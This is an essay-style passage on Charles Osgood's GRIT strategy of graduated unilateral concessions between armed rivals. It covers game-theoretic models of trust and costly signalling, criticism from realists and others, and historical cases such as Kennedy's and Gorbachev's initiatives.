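# Graduated unilateral concessions as a way to build trust between adversaries

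## Osgood's plan for reducing tension step by step

In graduated unilateral concession, one side tries to reduce hostility with an adversary by making a small, visible concession without first negotiating a deal. It invites the other side to reciprocate and makes larger concessions if it does. The American psychologist Charles Osgood developed the idea into a full plan around 1960, and most writers on the subject use his acronym, GRIT (graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction). The best-known cases are President Kennedy's approach to the Soviet Union in 1963 and Mikhail Gorbachev's force cuts in the late 1980s.

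A unilateral concession here means a step that a government takes, without a prior agreement, to benefit or reassure the other side. The other side reciprocates when it makes a concession in response, which need not be of the same kind or size. Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, recommend that governments consider unilateral concessions while treaties are collapsing and formal talks have stalled.

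### The arms race and the security dilemma

Osgood wrote when tensions between the United States and the Soviet Union were high. Both countries had hydrogen bombs and were building missiles to carry them across the world in half an hour. In May 1960 Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a summit in Paris collapsed over it. The Berlin Wall went up in August 1961, and within weeks the Soviet Union resumed nuclear tests after a pause of almost three years.

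That October Osgood spoke to Tocsin, a student disarmament group at Harvard. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reports his view that every move in the Cold War drew a matching military and psychological reaction, so that each side confirmed the other's picture of it as a bogeyman. Negotiation looked futile in that atmosphere, but Osgood was hopeful that if the two governments copied each other's hostile moves so promptly, they might copy friendly ones too. He pointed to an exchange earlier that year, when the Soviet Union returned airmen from an American RB-47 reconnaissance plane and Kennedy repeated that U-2 flights had ended. He said the tone of editorials in both countries changed markedly.

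Osgood was describing what political scientists call a security dilemma, in which the steps one side takes to protect itself make the other side less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars, but states seldom have protection of that kind. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy also threatened countries with colonies or overseas trade, including Germany. British ministers saw that a German fleet endangered Britain but often overlooked the danger their own fleet posed to Germany.

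Two simple games help show what a concession could do about this. Jervis takes the first from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. A hunter who leaves to chase a rabbit gets it, but he likes rabbit less than venison, and the others go hungry. In the arms-race version, two governments each choose to disarm or arm. Each cell of the table lists our payoff first and the rival's second, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

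| Stag hunt | Rival disarms | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| We disarm | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| We arm | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The prisoner's dilemma differs only in the order of the two best outcomes. Each side most prefers to be armed while the other is not.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival disarms | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| We disarm | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| We arm | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Let p be our estimate of the probability that the rival will disarm, and let the payoffs measure how much we value each outcome. In the stag hunt, disarming is worth 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, and arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Disarming is better whenever p is above one half. So two governments that both want peace above everything can end up heavily armed because neither is confident enough that the other will disarm, and anything that raises that confidence can lead them to disarm. In the prisoner's dilemma, disarming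 is worth 1 + 2p and arming is worth 2 + 2p. Arming is always better by one point, and no amount of reassurance changes that if the two sides play only once. Jervis notes that if they expect to meet repeatedly, each has something to lose by cheating, and the situation becomes more like the stag hunt.

Jervis puts most emphasis on how much a state loses if it is exploited, represented by the 1 in the tables. A hunter who will starve if he misses today's meal may chase the rabbit even though he prefers venison and trusts his companions. If we replace the 1 in the stag hunt with −6, a state must be almost 90 per cent sure that its rival will disarm before disarming makes sense. When the loss is bearable, however, a state can wait and see what the other does before choosing.

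Later writers express the same contrast by distinguishing benign parties, which prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting the other side (as in the stag hunt), from hostile parties, which prefer to exploit. In the formal models, trust is the probability that one party assigns to the other being benign. Reassurance means convincing the other party that one's goals are compatible with its own. A government considering a first concession does not know which type it faces, and Osgood's rules make most sense as advice to someone in that position.

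### The rules

Osgood (1959) began making his case in *Suggestions for winning the real war with communism*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. He named the plan in *Graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction* (1960) and set it out in full in a 1962 book, *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an American magazine, reprinted several of the book's rules, along with Osgood's description of the plan as "an arms race in reverse".

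Osgood started from the premise that a government should keep enough nuclear force throughout the process to retaliate against an attack, so that no concession, however badly it turned out, could threaten the country's survival. This separates him from the advocates of unilateral disarmament, with whom critics often grouped him. Sarah Bidgood notes in her study of GRIT that in a 1980 article he restated the plan as ten criteria that put much more emphasis on protecting the initiator if the other side defects.

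The first steps should be small but noticeable. In the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), Matthew Bunn, a Harvard specialist on nuclear policy, says a step must be small and reversible enough not to endanger security, yet large and indisputable enough to persuade the adversary that something has really changed. A step nobody notices is safe but achieves nothing. Shrinking every gain and loss in the stag hunt by the same proportion leaves the level of confidence at which disarming becomes worthwhile at one half. But small steps let the initiator learn something about the rival at a tolerable risk, before anything vital is at stake.

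Osgood wanted the government to announce each step publicly before carrying it out, and to identify it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension. Otherwise the other side could explain a troop withdrawal as a budget cut or a sign of weakness, or miss it altogether. An announcement also lets the adversary check whether the government does what it promised. Osgood wanted the field, place and timing of the step to be unpredictable before the announcement, presumably so that the adversary could not prepare a dismissal. Bidgood and Revill, drawing on three American and Soviet cases, amend this plan by advising governments to discuss an initiative privately with the other side first, because a public surprise looks so much like a propaganda stunt.

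The central part of the plan is that the initiator carries out the announced step whether or not the other side has promised anything. Ordinarily, each government waits for the other to move and meanwhile tries to extract concessions. Making the step depend on a promise would leave both waiting again. Osgood added that the initiatives must continue "over a considerable time period", regardless of whether the other side responded at once and regardless of trouble elsewhere. A suspicious government may well need to see several steps before it trusts the first.

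The other side must be able to check the deed. Osgood told his Harvard audience that words will be misunderstood until deeds clarify them, but a deed can clarify words only if the other side can observe it. The rule guards against honest doubt as well as cheating, and it is hard to satisfy without an agreement. Bidgood and Revill point out that unilateral measures usually come without any agreed inspection, so the other side must rely on its own satellites and sensors. The initiator can still choose steps that are easy to see, or open a site and show what it has done.

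The steps should also vary in field and place. Osgood listed cultural, scientific, economic, political and legal initiatives as well as military ones. His examples at Harvard included withdrawing from some foreign bases and rebuilding the American early-warning system so that it served both countries, which would show that Washington did not intend to strike first. Varying the steps avoids weakening any one part of the country's defences too much. It also gives the adversary several areas in which to reciprocate, which helps when the two arsenals differ so much that matching cuts make little sense.

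In each announcement, the initiating government explicitly invites its adversary to reciprocate in some form, but does not demand it. A demand would turn the concession into an opening bid or an ultimatum, and an adversary that then did something friendly would appear to be giving in. Because the form is left open, the adversary can choose a response it can defend at home.

The risk the initiator takes in each new step depends on how the adversary responded to the previous ones. If the adversary responds well, the initiator takes a larger step. If the adversary stays silent or exploits the concession, the initiator does not increase the risk, and this is its main protection against losing more with each concession. Osgood warned that if the initiator is insincere, allies and enemies will soon find out and treat the initiatives accordingly.

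These rules partly conflict. Osgood says to continue regardless of immediate reciprocation, but in Bunn's summary, unanswered steps can be reversed. A government can do both by continuing to take small steps in new fields while withdrawing any step the adversary has abused, but "a considerable time period" does not specify when to give up. Reversibility raises a harder problem. It makes a step safe, but a deceiver may also be happy to take a step that is safe and easily undone. Bidgood and Revill advise states that want an answer to choose measures that require sacrifice and are difficult to reverse, which is nearly the opposite of Bunn's advice.

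### Five steps, answered and exploited

To illustrate how the rules work together, suppose states A and B are armed rivals. The stake in each of A's steps is the amount A would lose and B would gain if B took full advantage of it, measured in small, equal units. A could lose 40 units before anyone doubted its ability to retaliate. A doubles the stake after each good response from B and otherwise keeps it at one unit.

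| Step | If B answers | If B exploits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A frees B's detained fishermen (1 unit). B frees two of A's journalists. | A frees the fishermen (1 unit). B calls it propaganda and keeps the journalists. |
| 2 | A suspends spy flights along the border (2 units). B stops jamming A's radio broadcasts. | A suspends patrols in a disputed strait (1 unit). B sends in its own ships. |
| 3 | A withdraws a tank regiment (4 units). B moves artillery back from the border. | A resumes its patrols, and no more than that, and offers university places to B's students (1 unit). B takes the places and offers none. |
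| 4 | A closes a missile base while B's officers watch (8 units). B halts tests of a new missile. | A gives advance notice of its army exercises (1 unit). B uses the notice to stage a show of force. |
| 5 | A stops making material for warheads (16 units). B does the same and proposes a treaty. | A stops giving notice and lowers a tariff for one season (1 unit). B makes no answer. |

In the first branch, A has put 31 units at risk by the end and has gained a good deal in return. B's responses never exactly match A's steps, and the plan doesn't require them to. In the second branch, A has risked 5 units over five steps and has taken back what it could. It has also learned something about B and can tell its public and allies that it tried.

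A more awkward possibility is that B answers the first four steps faithfully and exploits the fifth. If its answers were worth as much as A's concessions, B has given 15 units and received 15, and now takes 16 without giving anything back. Bidgood reports that the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler makes this objection in general terms: nothing in GRIT itself ensures that a party which behaved well over small matters will behave well over large ones, and the temptation to cheat grows with each round. The retaliation rule keeps the final betrayal from being fatal but does not prevent it. Whether A can use an early concession to distinguish a patient deceiver from an honest rival is a question for the formal models.

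### Appeasement, bargaining and tit for tat

Osgood's plan differs from appeasement, the charge critics usually raise first. An appeaser gives a threatening power what it has demanded, hoping the demands will then stop. Osgood's initiator chooses its own concessions, which nobody has demanded, keeps its forces, and doesn't enlarge the concessions if they go unanswered. In the second branch above, for example, A resumed its patrols as soon as B moved into the strait. The two policies can look alike for a step or two, especially to the adversary, so the initiator has good reason to announce its policy and keep its means of retaliation visible.

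In a negotiated exchange, the two sides agree on who gives what, and how to check it, before anyone gives anything. This protects both sides, but it requires some trust to begin with and can take years. A unilateral step is quick, and each government can fit its steps to its own forces. However, as Bidgood and Revill observe, nothing guarantees that the other side will respond, and either side can change its mind. Osgood, who described GRIT as "more like courtship than marriage, more like a conversation than a prayer", considered the two approaches compatible and thought that unilateral steps might give negotiations the momentum they lacked.

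In tit for tat, a rule for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move. Like GRIT, it rewards cooperation and does not reward exploitation. But the governments Osgood had in mind were already in conflict, and two players who are already punishing each other will continue forever if each copies the other's last move. The sociologists Bartos and Wehr give the Sicilian vendetta as an example, and propose a version of tit for tat in which a party occasionally de-escalates unilaterally. GRIT makes such unilateral moves a policy, varies their size and explains them publicly, whereas basic tit for tat has moves of one size and no communication.

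### Etzioni's symbolic first steps

Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist then at Columbia University, arrived at a similar plan in the same years and called it gradualism. He too wanted one side to begin with limited gestures and ask for nothing in return, but his theory relied more on psychology. He argued that years of hostility had left each side unable to interpret the other's proposals accurately, so the first task was to improve communication, for which symbolic gestures were enough. Substantial arms reductions would come later, once the mood had changed and the two governments could make them together. He saw arms control as a step toward abolishing the weapons.

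Osgood also allowed for cultural and scientific gestures, so he and Etzioni differed in emphasis. But Osgood was willing to include military steps such as base withdrawals among the unilateral initiatives, and to take greater risks as the adversary reciprocated. Etzioni's opening moves risked almost nothing. He described the strategy as one of maximum gain and minimum regret, and he was surely right about the regret, since a government loses very little if its friendly speech is rebuffed. But a hostile government could make the same speech at equally little risk, so symbolic steps depend on the adversary's willingness to revise its opinion on thin evidence. Etzioni came to think that Kennedy's 1963 initiatives had tested the theory.

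### A strategy without a theory?

The most searching early criticism came from a sympathiser, the American sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz. His mid-1960s essay *Unilateral Initiatives*, subtitled "A Strategy in Search of a Theory", discussed Osgood together with the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the political scientist Mulford Sibley. It distinguished unilateral initiatives from unilateral disarmament, by which Horowitz meant the total and rapid dismantling of one side's forces. He thought the idea of unilateral initiatives noble, but objected that its supporters had a procedure and no account of politics to explain why it should work. He argued that deterrence and disarmament rest on different theories of what keeps the peace, while acting alone and acting jointly are only different methods of pursuing disarmament.

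Some of Horowitz's objections do not apply to Osgood's plan. Horowitz says that advocates of initiatives uniformly assume the American and Soviet systems are converging, and replies that coexistence might instead sharpen the struggle between them. Etzioni did expect some convergence, but Osgood's rules do not need it. They require only that each government notice what the other does and that both have something to gain from a lower risk of war. Horowitz also says the strategy assumes that altruism is as strong a motive as egoism. But a government that keeps its missiles, begins by giving up only what it can safely lose, and waits for an answer before risking more is hardly relying on the altruism of others. Such a government also does not fit Horowitz's division between deterrence and disarmament, because it relies on deterrence to begin disarming.

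Horowitz's point about irrationality is better. He says that officials under stress do not reason calmly, and that nothing shows a highly rational policy can succeed among highly irrational people. Osgood could reply that he started from this fact, and that he asked for repeated, public and varied deeds because a frightened government will misread the first one. That reply addresses the adversary's leaders but not the people at home. Horowitz doubted that arms workers, who depended on the Cold War for their jobs, would support a policy that threatened them. He also thought ideological competition had become too useful in American politics for any government to drop it easily. Osgood's rules include no way to hold a domestic coalition together while the initiatives go unanswered.

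Horowitz would also have reversed the order of events. He thought unilateral initiatives would become more feasible once the two powers had reached limited agreements on matters such as accidental war and the spread of nuclear weapons, and had eased the disputes over Berlin, Cuba and South-East Asia. Osgood proposed initiatives because he thought agreements were out of reach without them. Osgood's rules do not settle which order is right, how much a given step should change the adversary's mind, or what happens when the adversary is in fact hostile and patient. Horowitz was right that the plan lacked a theory to answer these questions.

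## When a concession proves good intentions

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the American political scientist Kydd supplied much of the theory that Horowitz had found missing. He treats a concession as a costly signal, meaning an act that only a benign government would find worthwhile. An adversary can therefore learn from the concession without believing what the government says about it. Kydd's central result is that two trustworthy players can reassure each other if trustworthy players will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will.

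Kydd developed the model further in a 2005 book, and Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, gave it dollar payoffs so they could test it on students. Those payoffs are simple enough that we can work out by hand when a concession proves good intentions.

### Two rounds and two types

Two governments are each either benign or hostile, and each knows its own type but not the other's. For simplicity, both start with the same level of trust, t. In each of two rounds, they simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Between rounds, each sees what the other did and revises its trust.

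The second round represents the main issue, such as a treaty on the main arsenals. The first round is an early test with different stakes. The stakes ratio, alpha, is the first-round stakes divided by the second-round stakes, so an alpha of 0.5 means that every first-round payoff is half the size of its second-round counterpart. The second-round payoffs are as follows.

| What happens | Benign party gets | Hostile party gets |
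|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | $1.00 | $0.67 |
| It defects, the other cooperates | $0.67 | $1.00 |
| Both defect | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| It cooperates, the other defects | $0 | $0 |

These are the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma again, in dollars. The calculations below use exact thirds.

In the second round, neither party has later rounds to consider, so a hostile party defects, which earns it a third more whatever the other side does. Only a benign rival will cooperate, so a benign party faces the same stag hunt as before and cooperates when trust, t, is above one half. If trust starts lower than that, the main treaty fails unless something in the first round raises trust.

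### The smallest and largest useful step

Suppose that in the first round benign parties cooperate and hostile parties defect. Each side can then learn from a single move whether the other is benign or hostile. This pattern can last only if neither type would do better by behaving like the other.

A hostile party that imitates a benign one gives up a third of alpha in the first round. Against a cooperative rival it gets two thirds of alpha instead of all of it, and against a defector it gets nothing instead of a third of alpha. In return, a benign rival will trust it and cooperate later, which gives the hostile party 1 instead of the one third it would have received if exposed. The rival is benign with probability t, so this gain is worth 2t/3 on average. Imitation is therefore worthwhile when alpha/3 is less than 2t/3, and a hostile party stops imitating once alpha is at least 2t.

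A benign party that cooperates in the first round expects the same later reward, 2t/3, because with probability t its rival is also benign and they cooperate over the main stakes. Its cost is different because it gains a third of alpha if the rival is benign and loses a third of alpha if the rival is hostile, for an average cost of alpha(1 − 2t)/3. If t is one half or more, there is no average cost, and a benign party will cooperate at any stakes. If t is below one half, it will cooperate as long as alpha is no more than 2t/(1 − 2t).

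The first step must therefore fall between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t).

| Trust (t) | Smallest alpha that deters imitation | Largest alpha a benign party will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0204 |

This supports Osgood's advice that suspicious rivals should begin small. With these payoffs, some size of concession works however low trust is, and Yoder and Haynes quote Kydd's 2005 claim that security seekers can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". But the range of workable sizes narrows quickly as trust falls. At a trust of one third, the largest workable concession is three times the smallest. At 0.1 it is only a quarter larger than the smallest, and at 0.01 a government would have to judge the size of its concession to within about 2 per cent.

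With trust at one third, the sums for three possible first steps come out like this, if everyone else behaves as described above.

| Alpha | Hostile party's gain from imitating | Benign party's gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +9 cents | +18 cents |
| 1 | −11 cents | +11 cents |
| 3 | −78 cents | −11 cents |

Benign and hostile parties both want to make a concession of 0.4, so making it doesn't show which type a party is. Neither wants to make a concession of 3. At 1, only the benign party does better by making the concession than by refusing, so making it proves good intentions.

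The two limits also match the predictions Yoder and Haynes list for their experiment, which combined three levels of trust with alphas of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 and 2. At a trust level of one third, they predict separation at alphas of 0.8 and 1. An alpha of 2 is exactly at the upper limit for that trust level, where a benign party is indifferent, and they count it as a case in which everyone defects. At a trust level of one half, the lower limit is 1, and they predict separation at alphas of 1 and 2. At two thirds, the lower limit rises to 1.33, so they predict separation only at 2.

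### What happens outside the window

If the step is too large, benign and hostile parties both defect in both rounds. Because both types act the same way, neither side learns whether the other is benign, and even two benign governments stay in their arms race.

The effect of a concession that is too small depends on how much trust already exists. When trust (t) is at least one half, both benign and hostile parties make the concession, so it does not change the level of trust. Benign parties still cooperate in the second round because the odds are good enough for them, and hostile parties then exploit them. High trust therefore makes a deceiver harder to expose. With trust at two thirds, a first step would have to put a third more at risk than the main treaty to deter hostile parties from imitating it, and few governments would consider that a first step.

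When t is below one half, hostile parties imitate the concession only some of the time. If they all did, trust would stay too low for anyone to cooperate in the second round, and the imitators would have conceded for nothing. Suppose there are 300 possible rivals, of whom 100 are benign. If all the benign rivals and half of the 200 hostile ones make the concession, a rival that has made it is benign with probability one half, which is just enough to make cooperation worth considering. If more hostile rivals imitated, trust would be too low for them to exploit. In this mixed outcome, the concession is some evidence that a rival is benign, and benign parties sometimes cooperate over the main stakes and sometimes lose by doing so.

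The lower limit also resolves the question that Wheeler's objection to GRIT left open, about a rival that behaves well over small matters and cheats over a large one. In the earlier five-step example, A risked 8 units on its fourth step and 16 on its fifth, a stakes ratio of one half. If the last two steps are treated as the model's two rounds, a hostile B that believes there is more than a one-in-four chance that A is benign does better by reciprocating the fourth step and betraying A on the fifth. A's doubling rule limits its early losses, but it exposes a patient deceiver only if that deceiver is also rather pessimistic about A. To learn more, A would have to make the stakes of its last test nearly as large as those of the step that follows.

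The model also doesn't guarantee that two benign parties will use the window when they have one. If each expects the other to defect in both rounds whatever happens, its best response is to do the same, at every level of trust and every stakes ratio. Yoder and Haynes, like Kydd, set this outcome aside as unrealistic for parties that trust each other enough to do better. That seems fair for trusting parties, but less obviously so for two governments that have spent fifteen years copying each other's hostile moves. Osgood's announcements have some use in that case, since the rival can learn from them which outcome the initiator is aiming at.

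### When no first step is the right size

Yoder and Haynes give a general reason to expect that a workable step exists. Both types lose equally if the other side exploits them, but only a hostile party also forgoes a gain when it cooperates, so a benign party should always be more willing to cooperate. This reasoning accounts for what each type risks or gives up by taking the first step, but not for the reward, which is the same for both types in the table above because a successful deceiver ends up with the same dollar as an honest partner.

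If a hostile party gains more from deceit than in that case, there may be no concession that a benign party would make and a hostile one would not. Suppose the hostile party values exploiting a cooperative rival at 2 instead of 1, and trust is 0.1. It now keeps imitating until alpha reaches about 0.38, because the chance to exploit its rival later is worth the wait. A benign party still refuses any risk above 0.25, so it would reject a step of 0.3 that a hostile party would take. Kydd's condition fails because the hostile party is now more willing to take a risk than the benign one. Similarly, a hostile government that expects to grow stronger has more reason to imitate, because its gain from later exploitation grows with its power.

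Jervis put most weight on the loss from misplaced trust, and the model supports this view. If a party that cooperates against a defector loses 3 instead of getting nothing, and the other payoffs stay the same, then at a trust of one third the window shifts from 0.67–2 to roughly 0.095–0.105. A first step of about a tenth of the main stakes would still work, but no foreign ministry can measure a troop withdrawal precisely enough to stay within that window.

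An extra round can help when trust is too low for any single first step to separate benign rivals from hostile ones. In the earlier case, exploitation is worth 2 and trust is 0.1. Suppose the parties now play three rounds, with stakes of 0.18, 0.8 and 1. Out of 1,000 possible rivals, 100 are benign and 900 are hostile. The benign ones will accept the small first risk. The hostile ones do equally well by grabbing the small prize or waiting for a larger one, so suppose that 600 grab and 300 wait. A party that sees its rival cooperate then knows it faces one of 400, of whom 100 are benign, so its trust has risen from 0.1 to 0.25. At that level the window for the next step runs from about 0.71 to 1, which includes the stake of 0.8. The remaining 300 hostile rivals reveal themselves by grabbing it, and the benign ones can cooperate over the main stakes in confidence.

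Economists call this approach "starting small". In models by Joel Watson and others, partners who doubt each other begin with a low level of cooperation and gradually raise it to the maximum. Under some conditions, they can reach that maximum however pessimistic they were at first. Kydd's *Overcoming Mistrust* (2000) formalises the same intuition for groups of any size. It also presents a related model in which trust grows even between purely self-interested parties, provided that they keep meeting.

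Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied bargaining and deterrence, made the basic point earlier in *The Strategy of Conflict*. The forum essay *Iterated Trust Kickstarters* retells his problem with two business partners. If Alice and Bob each put in a million dollars, they get their money back plus half a million, but if only one pays in, the other can run off with the money. They can split the investment into many small stages so that neither ever risks a million dollars at once. This works less well if both know which stage is the last, because a selfish partner will cheat on that stage, the other will expect it and cheat on the one before, and so on back to the first. The partners need either an open-ended relationship or some chance that the other is honest, which is t in Kydd's model.

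Two honest parties that spend years on small exchanges forgo the larger gains they could have had from the start, and a party can easily test its partner too little or too much. The working paper *Building Trust* compares gradual trust with a simpler arrangement in which a party must trust completely or not at all. It finds, in theory and in experiments, that gradualism sometimes leaves the two sides with less in total. An all-or-nothing choice can force a decision that gradual steps let the parties put off. More and smaller steps are therefore not always better, though a government with nuclear weapons aimed at it can rarely risk trusting its adversary completely.

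### The case for assuming the worst

Offensive realists think this whole effort is mistaken. They hold that great powers must compete for as much power as they can get because no authority stands above states to protect them. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) reports that John Mearsheimer's best-known statement of the view includes the assumptions that states can never be certain of each other's intentions, that survival is their primary goal and that they act rationally. He concludes that states will fear one another, rely on themselves and maximise their power.

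The political scientist Rosato (2015) argues in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to what it intends. In a later book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, he calls his position intentions pessimism and claims that great powers can rarely if ever get the information they would need to be confident of each other's intentions. He applies this even to supposed cases of mutual trust, such as Germany and Russia in Bismarck's time and the rapprochement between Britain and the United States around 1900. In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, he therefore expects that great powers always face the dilemma and almost always compete.

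Yoder and Haynes describe the objection as a Goldilocks problem. When a state is insecure or distrustful, even a benign government finds a meaningful concession too dangerous. A hostile government, meanwhile, loses little by behaving well when exploitation is difficult, and can wait for a better opportunity. Realists doubt that conditions between these two extremes ever arise in practice.

Montgomery (2006) argues in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only if offensive forces look different from defensive ones and neither attack nor defence has the advantage. If defence has the advantage, every state prefers defensive weapons, so choosing them proves little, and a government needs large concessions to show that it is benign. If attack has the advantage, a state that gives up offensive forces may not survive. Montgomery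 illustrates the argument with the Anglo-German naval race, Nikita Khrushchev's troop cuts and Gorbachev's arms policies. In terms of Kydd's model, military technology determines the payoffs, which in turn determine the range of concessions that are both convincing and safe enough to make. Montgomery thinks that technology usually leaves little or no such range.

In *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2016), Charles Glaser, Kydd and colleagues replied to Rosato's article in the same journal, *International Security*. Glaser, a political scientist, and Kydd had by then argued for years that uncertainty alone does not force states to compete. To cooperate, a state with the payoffs above needs only to think its rival is more likely benign than not. A rational government that puts the probability that its rival is benign at 90 per cent should act differently from one that puts it at 10 per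 cent, but if both assume the worst, they will act alike.

Competition also carries a risk. Yoder and Haynes attribute to Glaser, Kydd and others the argument that a state very unsure of its rival's intentions may do better to gamble on cooperation than to arm, because arming ensures a spiral of hostility with a rival that might have been benign. In the payoff table, two benign parties that both defect get a third of what they could have had. Realists count what a state loses when a hostile rival exploits it, but they tend to leave out what benign states lose by competing with each other.

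Yoder and Haynes call offensive realism incoherent as a theory of rational behaviour. They are right that uncertainty about another state's intentions does not justify assuming the worst. But the theory's conclusion that states will mostly compete could still be true, because rational governments with a great deal to lose may find the window too narrow to hit. The conclusion may also hold for people who are not fully rational, since the students in their experiment cooperated much less often than the model predicts.

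### Doubt about the weapons and misread concessions

Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, make a stronger case for pessimism. In their model, cooperation fails between states that each know the other is trustworthy. The governments are unsure whether military technology favours attack, which would put them in a prisoner's dilemma, or defence, which would put them in a stag hunt. Each government receives its own slightly inaccurate estimate.

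A government will arm if its estimate clearly shows that attack has the advantage. If its estimate falls just short of that point, its rival's estimate is about as likely to be higher as lower, so there is a roughly even chance that the rival will arm. In the cases that Acharya and Ramsay examine, that is enough to make arming the better choice. A government with a slightly more reassuring estimate must then worry about facing a rival in that position, so it arms too. Acharya and Ramsay prove that this chain of reasoning never stops, so nobody cooperates, however accurate the estimates are. Letting one side send messages that require no sacrifice beforehand doesn't change the outcome, and even when both sides can send a simple message, cooperation still fails under a range of conditions.

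Yoder and Haynes point out that this doesn't refute Kydd's argument, since Acharya and Ramsay allow governments to talk but not to make sacrifices. This is correct, but a concession that proves good intentions still cannot settle whether the weapons favour attack. Some concessions could help with both problems. A government that dismantles its bridging equipment and forward tank units shows something about its aims and also makes a surprise attack harder, which reduces the danger feared by the governments in Acharya and Ramsay's analysis.

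Kydd's model also assumes that each side sees the other's move correctly. Suppose instead that trust is one third, the first step is the right size, and a benign party's concession goes unnoticed one time in ten. Of 300 possible rivals, 100 are benign and 200 are hostile. The benign rivals all make the concession, but 10 of their concessions go unnoticed, and the hostile rivals make none. A government that sees no concession will therefore put the chance that its rival is benign at 10 in 210, or about 5 per cent, down from one third. A benign rival whose concession goes unnoticed will look far more hostile than before, even though it took a risk for peace.

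One side may not know what the other has perceived, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky call a misunderstanding. In their repeated version of the security dilemma, a single misperception can begin a long and sometimes permanent spiral of conflict. Kydd had concluded from a one-round model that tragic spirals between two security seekers were probably a small share of conflicts. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that when the game repeats, such conflicts can remain fairly likely even as misperceptions become very rare. Osgood's rules about announcing each step and making it easy to check therefore seem more important than they do in Kydd's model, where nobody misses a concession.

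### Domestic decisions as signals

All these signals share a weakness, because how much the sender loses depends on what its rival does next. A country that withdraws tanks is worse off if its rival attacks. But many domestic decisions, such as freeing political prisoners, permitting private business or reforming the courts, bring a government most of their benefits and drawbacks whatever its rival does. If governments that want such reforms are also more likely to want peaceful relations, an adversary can learn something about a government's intentions from them.

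Suppose a domestic reform replaces the first round and benefits a benign government regardless of what the rival does. The benign government will then carry it out at any level of trust, because the rival can do little to exploit it. A hostile government that dislikes the reform can still imitate, but it can expect to gain at most 2t/3 of a dollar from the deceit, as before. At a trust of 0.1 that is less than seven cents, so a fairly small political loss is enough to deter it. The reform removes the upper limit on the size of the signal but not the lower one. Rivals that trust each other too little for arms cuts can therefore begin with a large domestic change.

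Ronald Reagan came to office convinced that he could not trust Soviet leaders with an arms agreement, and many of his officials believed that Moscow had broken every such agreement it had signed. Under Gorbachev, the Soviet authorities let the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov return from internal exile in 1986, issued many more exit visas to Soviet Jews, legalised some private enterprise and loosened control of the press. Soviet leaders expected greater openness to reduce corruption and make the economy more efficient, benefits that hardly depended on Washington. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, later wrote that Sakharov's release impressed some of Gorbachev's harshest sceptics. Jack Matlock, Reagan's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought that the Soviet foreign minister's new attitude to human rights did more than anything else to persuade Shultz that he and the minister had compatible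 goals.

Kydd illustrates his theory with Gorbachev's foreign policy, but his account and the one that credits domestic reforms can both be right. Several of the reforms came before the main arms agreements, so they may have created enough trust for the riskier steps. Gorbachev was also making proposals abroad throughout these years, however, so nobody can say what the reforms would have achieved alone.

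Rosato would object that domestic character is no guide to foreign intentions. The connection is certainly loose, since a reforming government may still want its neighbour's territory, but it can still be useful. Suppose that 80 per cent of benign governments would carry out a given reform, and that 20 per cent of hostile ones would too, for reasons of their own. If trust starts at 0.1, a reform raises it to about 0.31, which is far from proof. But if both sides' trust rises that far, the window for the size of a first military concession widens from 0.2–0.25 to roughly 0.6–1.6, and a government no longer has to judge that size with impossible precision.

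Reforms can reassure a rival without being liberal if they tend to accompany goals the rival can accept. When General Park Chung-hee seized power in South Korea in May 1961, American intelligence could not rule out that he was a long-term Communist agent, and Washington held back its support. Park suppressed Communists at home and pushed through economic reforms by authoritarian means. He could expect to gain from these measures whether or not the Americans responded, and for some months they gave him little in return. By October the American ambassador, Samuel Berger, reported that the new regime "offers much hope", and Kennedy received Park at the White House before the end of the year. Park was a client in need of aid, not an armed adversary, so the case provides little evidence about arms races, but it does show one side earning trust by making the first moves alone, without an early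 response.

Osgood's list of initiatives left room for domestic reforms, but they fit awkwardly into a planned series. A rival can learn about a government's intentions from a reform because the government chose it for its own reasons. If the government announces that it freed prisoners to invite a concession, its rival has reason to wonder whether it will lock them up again once it gets the concession.

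## Laboratory tests of conciliatory strategies

Osgood's rules and Kydd's model both depend on how people respond to a risky friendly act, which experimenters can observe. Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick published a test of Osgood's proposal in 1968, and other psychologists followed. They usually programmed an opponent to be conciliatory and measured how often people cooperated with it. Yoder and Haynes instead had students play each other, so one of them had to risk the first concession. People cooperated more with a conciliatory program than with the alternatives, but many would not take the first risk themselves.

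### Osgood's strategy against tit for tat

To test conciliatory strategies, psychologists usually have a volunteer play the prisoner's dilemma many times against a seemingly human opponent whose moves follow a script. They can give different volunteers different scripts and compare how often the volunteers cooperate.

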